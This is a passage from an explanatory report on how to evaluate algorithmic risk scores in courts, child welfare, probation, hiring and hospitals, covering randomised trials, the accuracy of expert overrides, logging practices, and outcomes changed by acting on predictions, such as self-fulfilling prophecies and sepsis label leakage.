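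No defendant's case was left to the PSA alone, but the experiment can still put limits on how it would have performed. Where the PSA and the judge agreed, they were equally right or wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. The judge did not see the PSA in 943 cases. Among these, the court knows what happened in the 195 where she was more lenient than the PSA, but not what would have happened had she followed the PSA in the 89 where she was stricter. If at least 143 of the 195 defendants caused no trouble, the PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, even if it was right about all 89.

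Using this kind of reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed hearings and new violent crime. It recommended bail too often for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also performed worse than the judge. These results come from interim data in one county, but they fit the wider evidence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

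### Two trials in child protection

Trials of child-welfare scores have been more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025, revised February 2026) report on a trial involving 4,681 children referred to a Colorado agency over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The researchers randomised households rather than single referrals, so a family kept the same status if someone reported it again.

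Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose score the teams could see. Another version of the paper reports a 29% reduction, so the exact size is uncertain. The agency investigated about as many families as before but chose them better, investigating more children who later came to harm and fewer healthier children.

Hospital records exist whether or not the agency investigates a family, so this outcome avoids the selective-labels problem. Fewer admissions could also mean that parents were avoiding hospitals for fear of being reported. Grimon and Mills found no change in admissions for cancer or COVID, or in total hospital visits, which makes that explanation less likely. They hadn't planned to limit the hospital analysis to children referred in the first year, but they report similar results for the full sample.

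The workers did not simply follow the score, and investigations of high-scoring children did not increase. Meeting notes suggest that the score freed workers to pay more attention to the current allegation and to changes in the family. Workers discussed the 1–20 score but apparently not the probability displayed with it, such as 14% for a score of 15. The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool helped children, but it doesn't show whether the tool's probabilities were accurate.

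A second trial found a more direct effect. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports might have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer live with the parents someone might have reported. Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities, although only about 4% of the children in the Colorado trial were Black.

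### Slow trials and null results

The obvious objection to trials is that they take too long. The hospital in the earlier example makes 10,000 AI recommendations a year and sees one serious injury per 2,000 recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a score had halved this rate, it would need about 94,000 recommendations with the score and 94,000 without, which would take almost 19 years.

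Trials can be much faster when many sites take part or the harm is more common. Both child-welfare trials took less than a year and a half. Researchers can also measure decisions before real-world outcomes are known. The primary outcomes in the Colorado trial's AEA RCT Registry entry include the time spent on each decision and the rate of investigation.

Simulations are faster still, and they let researchers include dangerous errors on purpose. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses rated their concern about ten patients, with and without AI help. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Explanations of the data made little difference. The average result of a trial could hide this danger if the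 AI was usually right. A simulation can't show whether patients would have been harmed, though, because nurses at work can consult colleagues and examine the patient.

A supplier may also replace the model before the trial ends. The Ben-Michael method partly solves this problem. Researchers can run a new model on the old cases and estimate limits on how much better or worse its decisions would be than the judge's, as they did with the language model. But they can't learn from old cases how a judge would respond to the new model's advice, so after each update an institution would need to keep randomising whether experts see the score in a small share of cases.

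The hardest objection to answer is that a trial can find no effect for several reasons. The score may be poor, the experts may ignore it, or the action they take may not help. The trial may also be too small to detect an effect. According to Grimon and Mills, COVID disruptions and a different way of randomising left a similar child-welfare trial unable to detect effects on children.

Researchers can narrow down the cause if they record each step from score to outcome. In Colorado, workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and children's outcomes did not improve when workers reported not seeing it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, a pattern that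 a trial recording only final outcomes would have missed.

The Dane County result is easier to interpret for the same reason. Disagreement between the judge and the PSA fell by 5.6 percentage points, so the judge did not ignore it. The PSA's recommendations led to more mistakes than the judge's decisions, so persuading the judge to follow them more closely would probably have made the decisions worse.

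## When experts override a score, are they right?

The Dane County judge made fewer mistakes than the PSA would have made alone, so she was right to override it at least some of the time. Tempest-Walters proposes that institutions test a score against experts' overrides while they wait for outcomes. This works if the overrides are usually right, but if they are usually wrong, a score can do well by matching the experts' errors.

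In the example of 1,000 cases, 61 of the 190 overrides (32%) prevented a failure. Failures are uncommon, so rejecting 190 recommendations at random would prevent only about 20. Rejecting 190 by score alone would prevent about 43.5, with 30 from rejecting all 100 recommendations in the high band and about 13.5 from rejecting 90 in the medium band. The experts prevented 61 failures instead of 43.5, so they must have noticed things that the score didn't reflect, even though most of their overrides were unnecessary.

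Holding the number of overrides fixed distinguishes skill from caution, because an expert who rejects twice as many recommendations will stop more failures even if she is no better at spotting them.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm's recommendations. The judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those rated 6, about 16% of cases. The judges detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

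For each judge, the researchers calculated the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They estimated what the rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release. They filled in the missing outcomes of detained defendants by extending the trend across stricter and more lenient judges.

The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

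The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. These experienced judges would then have done worse than chance, because they detained safer people than they released. The 9% is very uncertain, however, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, and each point changes the implied rate for detained defendants by about six.

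The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

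The 90% figure depends on the extrapolation from lenient judges. If the researchers had assumed nothing about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious estimate that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge still gives at least 87%. Judges might also have cared about different kinds of misconduct, but the result was similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, counted only new crimes, or weighted offences by their cost to society.

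A bigger limit on the finding is that these judges had little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who has examined a patient is more likely to know something that isn't reflected in the score.

### Officers who change a risk class

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which scores 15 facts about a person under supervision and assigns one of four risk classes. The class determines how closely officers supervise that person. An officer can choose a different class with a supervisor's approval.

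*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) checked the arrest records of 259,571 people over two years. Officers had overridden the tool's risk class for 10.6% of them, nearly always raising it. If the officers were correcting the tool's errors, their classes should have ranked those people's risk more accurately than the tool's did.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original class | AUC of officer's class |
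|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The new classes ranked people less accurately in every group, but the largest drop came from a policy on sex offences. Officers moved 93% of the people in that group into the highest class, so there was little difference in class left to rank them by. The group's AUC of 0.51 is evidence against such blanket treatment, not against officers' judgement of individuals.

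Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC by only 0.04. More than half of the reasons officers gave for them concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as drug use and criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. They also cite a Canadian study in which officers lowered 144 risk classes and raised 93. Prediction worsened there too, so excessive caution can't be the only reason overrides make prediction worse.

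A serious weakness of the study is that a higher risk class brings closer supervision. If an officer correctly recognizes a dangerous person and supervision prevents the crime, her override counts as a mistake in the comparison. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate is 15.0% under both sets of classes, but the rates have to match because both sets contain the same people. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't receive the extra supervision could show whether it prevented crimes.

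*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) uses the random assignment of parole officers in Georgia to estimate how overrides affect new arrests. It covers 8,352 people on parole whose scores were close to the boundary between two levels of supervision. New arrests fell when officers chose a higher level than the score implied, but didn't change significantly when they chose a lower one.

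The first result shows that closer supervision can prevent arrests, but not that officers chose the right people for it. Raising the level for the same number of people at random might have prevented as many. The second result is better evidence of skill. If closer supervision prevents arrests, removing it should lead to more of them, unless officers choose people who don't need it. But there were only 941 of these overrides, which may be too few to detect a modest increase in arrests. The study is a working paper, and Powell works for the department whose officers it assesses.

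### Managers who overrule a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether an applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group but could still hire anyone they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to override the test more often had hires who left sooner.

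Some of those apparent overrides may not have been overrides, because an applicant with a better score may have taken another job. Managers who make many exceptions may also run less pleasant workplaces, which would make their workers leave sooner regardless of their test scores. Length of employment is also only one part of being a good hire. The study is still informative about discretion, since the hires of a manager with real insight into applicants should have stayed more time on average, not less time.

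### Hotline workers who saw the wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County began giving workers at its child-maltreatment hotline a score from 1 to 20 for each referral. Because of a software fault, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, and the screen sometimes displayed a score that was too low or too high. This created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run themselves. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

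When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% of referrals for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the riskiest referrals as mandatory, so a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. Workers sent 66% of all marked referrals for investigation and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they noticed some of the errors. Some of the wrongly marked referrals they sent may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

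The investigations support the workers' judgement. In the same range of displayed scores, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. Acceptance for services is a second professional's decision, not a record of harm to a child, so it is weaker evidence than the hospital admissions in the Colorado trial.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still open the original records, which contained the correct information, and because they had learned to do the job before the score existed. They were therefore unusually well placed to catch the errors this fault caused. Their success in catching many of them doesn't show that they could improve on a score calculated from correct data.

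### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, not probabilities, but hospitals have recorded overrides of them for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, includes studies that tracked whether overrides led to adverse drug events (harm caused by a medicine).

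In one study, reviewers judged whether each override was appropriate. There were 16.5 definite or potential adverse events per 100 overrides they considered inappropriate, compared with 2.74 per 100 they considered appropriate. A separate study of dose alerts found rates of 5.0 and 1.3 per 100. So a second expert's opinion of an override can predict harm, which is some of the best support for using panels as a reference standard. This evidence would be weaker if the reviewers already knew which patients had come to harm.

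These figures show that a raw count of overrides mixes two groups with very different consequences. They don't show whether overriding an alert was more dangerous than following it, because that comparison requires the rate of harm among patients whose doctors followed the alert, including harm from withholding a drug they needed. In another study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate.

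### Doctors and predictions of death

*We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a June 2026 preprint by Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, directly tested doctors' agreement with a model's alerts as a predictor. It studied an American health system that alerts hospitalists, the doctors who care for patients on hospital wards, when a deep-learning model gives an inpatient a high risk of death. The alert is meant to prompt a conversation about the patient's wishes for treatment. Hospitalists answered 1,830 alerts between December 2020 and December 2024 and disagreed with 15.7%.

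The system treated a predicted risk of 25% or more as high. Saleska and colleagues compared two ways of narrowing this high-risk group, raising the cutoff to 50% or keeping only the patients about whom the doctor agreed. Both gave an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for predicting death within 30 days, little better than guessing. When a predictor has only two values, its AUC is the average of the proportion of patients who died that it flagged and the proportion of survivors that it didn't flag. For example, if doctors had agreed with 90% of the alerts about patients who died and 80% of those about survivors, leaving 20% of survivors unflagged, the AUC would be (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55.

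The figures are low partly because the task was hard, since the model had already removed the patients who were plainly safe. Doctors' agreement identified more of the patients who later died than the 50% cutoff did, but also produced more false alarms. The study covers only alerts that doctors answered, and it has not been peer reviewed.

Agreement was more strongly linked to what doctors did next. When they agreed with the score, they were much more likely to record a conversation about treatment goals, refer the patient to palliative care or change the instructions on resuscitation. Agreement may have led them to act, or they may have agreed more readily about patients for whom they already planned to act. Either way, the doctors' answers helped to explain whether the score had any effect, even though they were nearly useless for testing the score itself.

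### Reasons for an override that have nothing to do with accuracy

An expert who believes a score may still override it because she is pursuing a goal that the score leaves out. Allegheny's model predicts whether a child will enter foster care, but De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that workers want to find any child at risk, including those the county could help at home. A worker who investigates such a family despite a low score has not necessarily found an error in the score. Similarly, *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a paper on judges' resistance to risk tools, cites research on Virginia judges, who systematically departed from a sentencing tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if followed.

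Resources also limit what people can do. Allegheny's workers still sent about 45% of calls for investigation after the county introduced the score, probably because it was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. In a busy month, a worker might have to dismiss a referral that had a high score and that she also considered risky. Some federal probation officers raised a person's risk class because a condition such as location monitoring would take up more of their time, a reason Cohen and colleagues consider questionable.

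Experts sometimes override a warning they have hardly considered. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals whose software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Across inpatients and outpatients, doctors overrode 95% of alerts, with no recorded reason for 37.7%. With so many alerts, an override may mean only that the doctor wanted to finish the prescription.

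In the primary-care study, by contrast, many doctors who overrode an alert had taken it seriously. Doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 44% of overrides and "will adjust dose as recommended" for another 17%. These all counted as overrides, even though the doctors had accepted the warning and found another way to deal with the danger.

Prejudice can produce overrides too. *Ghosting the Machine* cites evidence from Kentucky that judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. If a tester treated those judges' decisions as correct, the score would appear to underestimate Black defendants' risk.

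### Why acceptance is no clearer

Agreement with a score can be just as hard to interpret, because someone who never looks at the score will still agree with it much of the time. In Dane County, the judge made the decision that the PSA recommended in 70% of the cases in which she hadn't seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who receive the PSA also follow its recommendations 70% of the time, so that rate doesn't by itself show that they defer to it.

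People may also accept advice they doubt because overriding it takes extra work and can expose them to liability. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, although an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To override the tool, she must document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right. If she orders the biopsy despite her doubts, the log records her as agreeing with the tool.

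Judges face similar pressures. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Anyone measuring agreement before the election would have concluded that the judges had come to trust the algorithm.

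Even the log's record of whether a doctor accepted or overrode an alert may be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many doctors who had apparently obeyed a drug alert later prescribed the same drug. The researchers counted an acceptance as an override if the doctor reordered the drug for the same patient within 48 hours.

### How much seeing the score changes decisions

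The observer effect is the change in experts' decisions caused by seeing the score. Albright measured it in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, recommending leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations may reduce the blame judges expect if a released defendant causes trouble. If so, a judge could change her decision without changing her opinion of the risk.

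Other studies also show that algorithms' recommendations influence people's decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, workers investigated 58% of the referrals that would have met the rule for mandatory cases. Afterwards, the share rose to 71%. But in a laboratory study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

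Seeing an AI's reasoning can also distort a reference standard that experts set deliberately. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5, first on their own and then with an AI judge's scores and comments in view. A researcher then set the official ratings based on the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The AI's scores differed from these official ratings by an average of 0.55 points, but from the average of the experts' blind ratings, with the highest and lowest removed, by 0.85. Some of the closer agreement with the official ratings may be justified, since the AI may have pointed out faults that the experts had missed. But a developer who reported only the 0.55 would give the AI credit for agreeing with a standard it had helped to set. Dong and colleagues recognize this and treat the blind ratings as the main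 comparison.

The experts tended to agree less with AI scores that the researchers had secretly altered by at least two points, so they were not simply copying the AI. Their agreement ratings separated 26 altered scores from 80 sound ones with an AUC of 0.77. However, the conditions favoured careful checking, because the researchers told experts to verify the scores and kept only errors that someone could confirm by watching the video.

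### Where overrides help and where they hurt

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of such policies, concludes that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm. The results for bail, hiring and federal supervision fit that conclusion, but those from the hotline and teaching-video studies do not. Differences between the settings may explain the mixed results.

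The experts who did well had relevant facts that the score lacked or had wrong. Hotline workers could read the correct records, and the teaching experts could watch the video. The bail judges had a few extra lines in a report, and some of those lines misled them. Probation officers often had no new facts and gave extra weight to one that the tool had already counted.

Experts are probably better at reviewing an AI's factual claims than at improving on its long-range forecasts. A person can check whether a database has lost a family's history, or whether a video contains the mistake an AI claims to have found, but nobody can check in advance whether a particular defendant will miss court. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova make a related distinction between diagnosis, where the truth is in principle available at the time, and predictions about what people will do.

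A score that errs consistently in one direction is also easier to improve on. The PSA recommended cash bail too often in Dane County, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, had suggested. A judge who was simply more lenient than the PSA could therefore have made better decisions without being better at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants. Correcting the PSA's cutoff for recommending cash bail might then achieve as much as the judge's overrides.

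These explanations are hypotheses, because they come from comparing a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. The right policy also depends on individual skill. A hospital should encourage overrides if its doctors resemble the best tenth of the bail judges and restrict them if its doctors resemble the rest, but it can't tell which group they resemble from the number of overrides alone.

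### What an institution should record

The most useful addition to an ordinary log is the decision the expert would have made before seeing the score. In the example of 1,000 cases, an ordinary log would show only that 32% of the 190 overrides prevented a failure. Suppose that experts had decided on 120 of those overrides before seeing the score, and that 50 of the 120 prevented a failure, compared with 11 of the 70 they decided on afterwards. The experts' own judgement was then right 42% of the time, while the overrides prompted by the score were right 16% of the time, about the same as picking medium-band cases at random.

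The first decision also reveals mistakes that an ordinary log records as acceptances. Suppose experts had meant to reject another 20 recommendations but accepted them because a low score reassured them, and 6 of the 20 failed. Their failure rate would be 30%, compared with 5% for the other 790 accepted recommendations. Asking for two decisions in every case would take too much time, but an institution could ask for them in a random sample of cases, in the same order as in the teaching-video study.

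Experts should also record whether they overrode the score because they think it is wrong, or because they agree with it but have another reason to act differently, such as a patient's refusal, a lack of beds, or a local rule. Only the first is evidence against the score. Menus need to offer the common reasons, because busy people write very little. In the primary-care study, doctors chose "other" for 20% of overrides but typed an explanation for fewer than 4%.

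The log should identify who made each decision. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes an emergency department where residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. A change in the staff rota could therefore alter the override rate even if the software stayed the same. Identifying the expert also lets reviewers look for people whose overrides are unusually good, but this takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably rate individual judges even with about 600 cases per judge.

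Finally, the institution needs the later outcomes of both accepted and overridden cases, and a record of what the expert did instead. If a parole officer overrides a low score and visits the parolee every week, and he doesn't reoffend, the outcome alone can't show whether the officer misjudged him or the visits kept him from offending. With a record of the visits, a tester could at least compare him with similar people who weren't visited.

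## Does acting on a score change the outcome it predicted?

The parolee's outcome was recorded, but the officer's weekly visits may have changed it. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect and distinguish it from selective labels, where a decision prevents the outcome from being observed.

Auditing the overridden cases doesn't solve this problem. In the example of 1,000 cases, experts accepted 30 recommendations in the high band, and 4 of those cases failed. Suppose the high scores had led doctors to monitor those 30 patients closely, which prevented 2 of the 4 failures. A complete audit of the band's 70 overrides would still find 26 that would have failed. The institution would add the 2 recorded failures and calculate a failure rate of 28% for the band, when the rate without the extra monitoring would have been 30%. No outcome would be missing, so the institution would have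 no reason to suspect an error.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital score gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating and another 100 a 10% risk, and both figures are right under usual care. The hospital then starts showing the score to doctors, who give everyone in the high-risk group a treatment that halves their risk.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
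| High-risk patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Low-risk patients who deteriorate | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Every measure gets worse because 20 more patients stayed well. In the log, a correct warning that led to effective treatment (a self-defeating prediction) looks just like a false alarm.

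A tester who doesn't adjust the outcomes for treatment would conclude that the stated 40% was twice the real risk, while one who does would conclude that it was right. They disagree partly because the score isn't defined as the risk under a particular treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the risk under usual care, because the 20% already includes the effect of her treatment. A manager planning how many intensive-care beds to staff needs the 20%.

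### Predictions that bring about what they predict

The opposite error can occur when doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die. Suppose a model gives each of 100 comatose patients a 5% chance of recovery, although 20 of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100 because of the prediction, all of them die. The model predicted 95 deaths, so the O:E ratio is 1.05 and the model looks accurate. With continued treatment, 80 would have died, and the ratio would have been 0.84, showing that the model was too pessimistic.

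*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, found that deaths from neurological injury occurred almost exclusively after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. The study cites other research in which a combination of two unfavourable test results never wrongly predicted a poor outcome. That is strong evidence that the tests are accurate only if doctors treated the patients for long enough to see whether they could recover.

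### How a harmful model can keep its AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest.

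Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, and assuming as the paper does that radiotherapy doesn't help against slow-growing tumours, the result might be:

| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months if all are treated | Alive at six months if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
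| Slow | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones. Under the new policy, these shares are 75% (60 of 80) and 67% (80 of 120). The AUC of a model with only two possible scores is the average of the two shares. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more people died within six months, which makes the model appear to have improved.

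The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the mix of patients stays the same. It also assumes that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat exactly those whose predicted probability is above a threshold. Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUC shows whether that group is doing better or worse.

| Who receives treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
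|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the first row and the deterioration score in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer these rules for checking models that hospitals have adopted without a proper evaluation, and do not recommend them as a test for new models.

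They also simulated different treatment effects. Even when the effects weren't extreme, the AUC of some harmful models rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. The simulations don't show how often this happens in hospitals. A high AUC on past data doesn't rule out harm, because harm depends on how the model changes treatment and what that treatment does.

### What calibration can reveal

A calibration test would have detected the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive six months but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A prediction of 40% can't match the survival rates both with and without treatment unless the two rates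 are equal.

The paper therefore shows that a harmful model can keep its discrimination, but not that it can also keep its calibration. Some harm could still go undetected if patients varied more than the proof assumes. For example, treatment might help half the patients with a given score and hurt the other half equally, which would leave the group's average outcome and the model's calibration unchanged.

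The result also applies only to outcomes that the decision can change. ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, predicts whether a tumour is malignant, which the choice of surgery doesn't affect. A hospital can therefore use it to choose better operations without making its calibration worse.

Where treatment does affect the outcome, a model can lose calibration because patients did better or because they did worse. In both examples above, the observed rate fell from 40% to 20%, which was a benefit when the outcome was deterioration but a harm when it was survival. A fall in survival might also mean that sicker patients had started to arrive, so the hospital needs to know how treatment changed before it corrects the model.

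### Retraining on altered outcomes

Hospitals often respond to lost calibration by retraining the model on recent patients. In the radiotherapy example, this would lower the predicted survival for fast-growing tumours from 40% to 20%. Doctors would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% of these patients would still survive. The model would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, and the latest data would contain no sign that the policy was causing deaths.

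Retraining the deterioration score could make it unstable. If treatment succeeded, a model retrained on the treated patients' outcomes would give the high-risk group a 20% risk. Doctors who treat only patients above 30% would then stop treating this group, and 40% would deteriorate. The next retraining would restore the 40% prediction, and the cycle would repeat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite earlier warnings about models that perform worse because people act on them. One of these, a 2019 paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, described prognostic models as future "victims of their own success".

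A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which Valdrighi and colleagues build on, gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down:

ε × β / γ < 1

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how strongly the training error's slope responds to changes in the data, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The theorem also requires the error function to be smooth and have a single minimum. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to a stable model by at least this ratio.

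Suppose doctors respond gradually, so that the observed risk is 60% minus half the predicted risk. If the model first predicts 60%, the observed risk will be 30%. If the hospital retrains the model after each round to match the observed rate, its predictions will go to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and eventually settle at 40%. With the Brier score as the training error, the ratio is 0.5, so each round halves the distance from 40%.

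At that point, the prediction is accurate for patients whose doctors respond to it as expected. But a patient whose doctor ignored the stated 40% would have a 60% risk. The radiotherapy model is also stable after retraining, so stability doesn't show that patients are better off. A sharp treatment threshold can violate the condition, as in the deterioration example, because a small change in the score can reverse the treatment decision for a whole group.

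### Sepsis scores before treatment begins

A doctor's actions can also affect the score itself. If she suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, a model that uses the patient's record may raise the score because of that order. The model then appears to have predicted sepsis, although the higher score partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the first Epic Sepsis Model depended on such late information. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The researchers counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

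| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before both the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was therefore no better than guessing before doctors began to act. Not all of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is due to leakage, because sepsis is also harder to predict earlier. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The score of a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

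Differences in length of stay may have further lowered the Epic model's AUC, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours.

Alerts are unlikely to explain the low AUC in the first Michigan study. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUC like this one could mean that a model had prompted treatment and prevented sepsis, which is possible in principle. But Kamran and colleagues point out that the first study had removed the stays in which the model could generate alerts, and its AUC of 0.63 was almost the same as their 0.62.

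Epic's spokesperson told Becker's that organizations with different workflows had published evidence that the same model improved patients' outcomes. An alert that comes after a doctor's first test could still help if it gets the patient antibiotics sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

A model can also alert clinicians too late because of the definition of sepsis it was trained on. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use for training. A model that correctly predicted Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would therefore alert these clinicians three hours after they would, on average, have started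 treatment.

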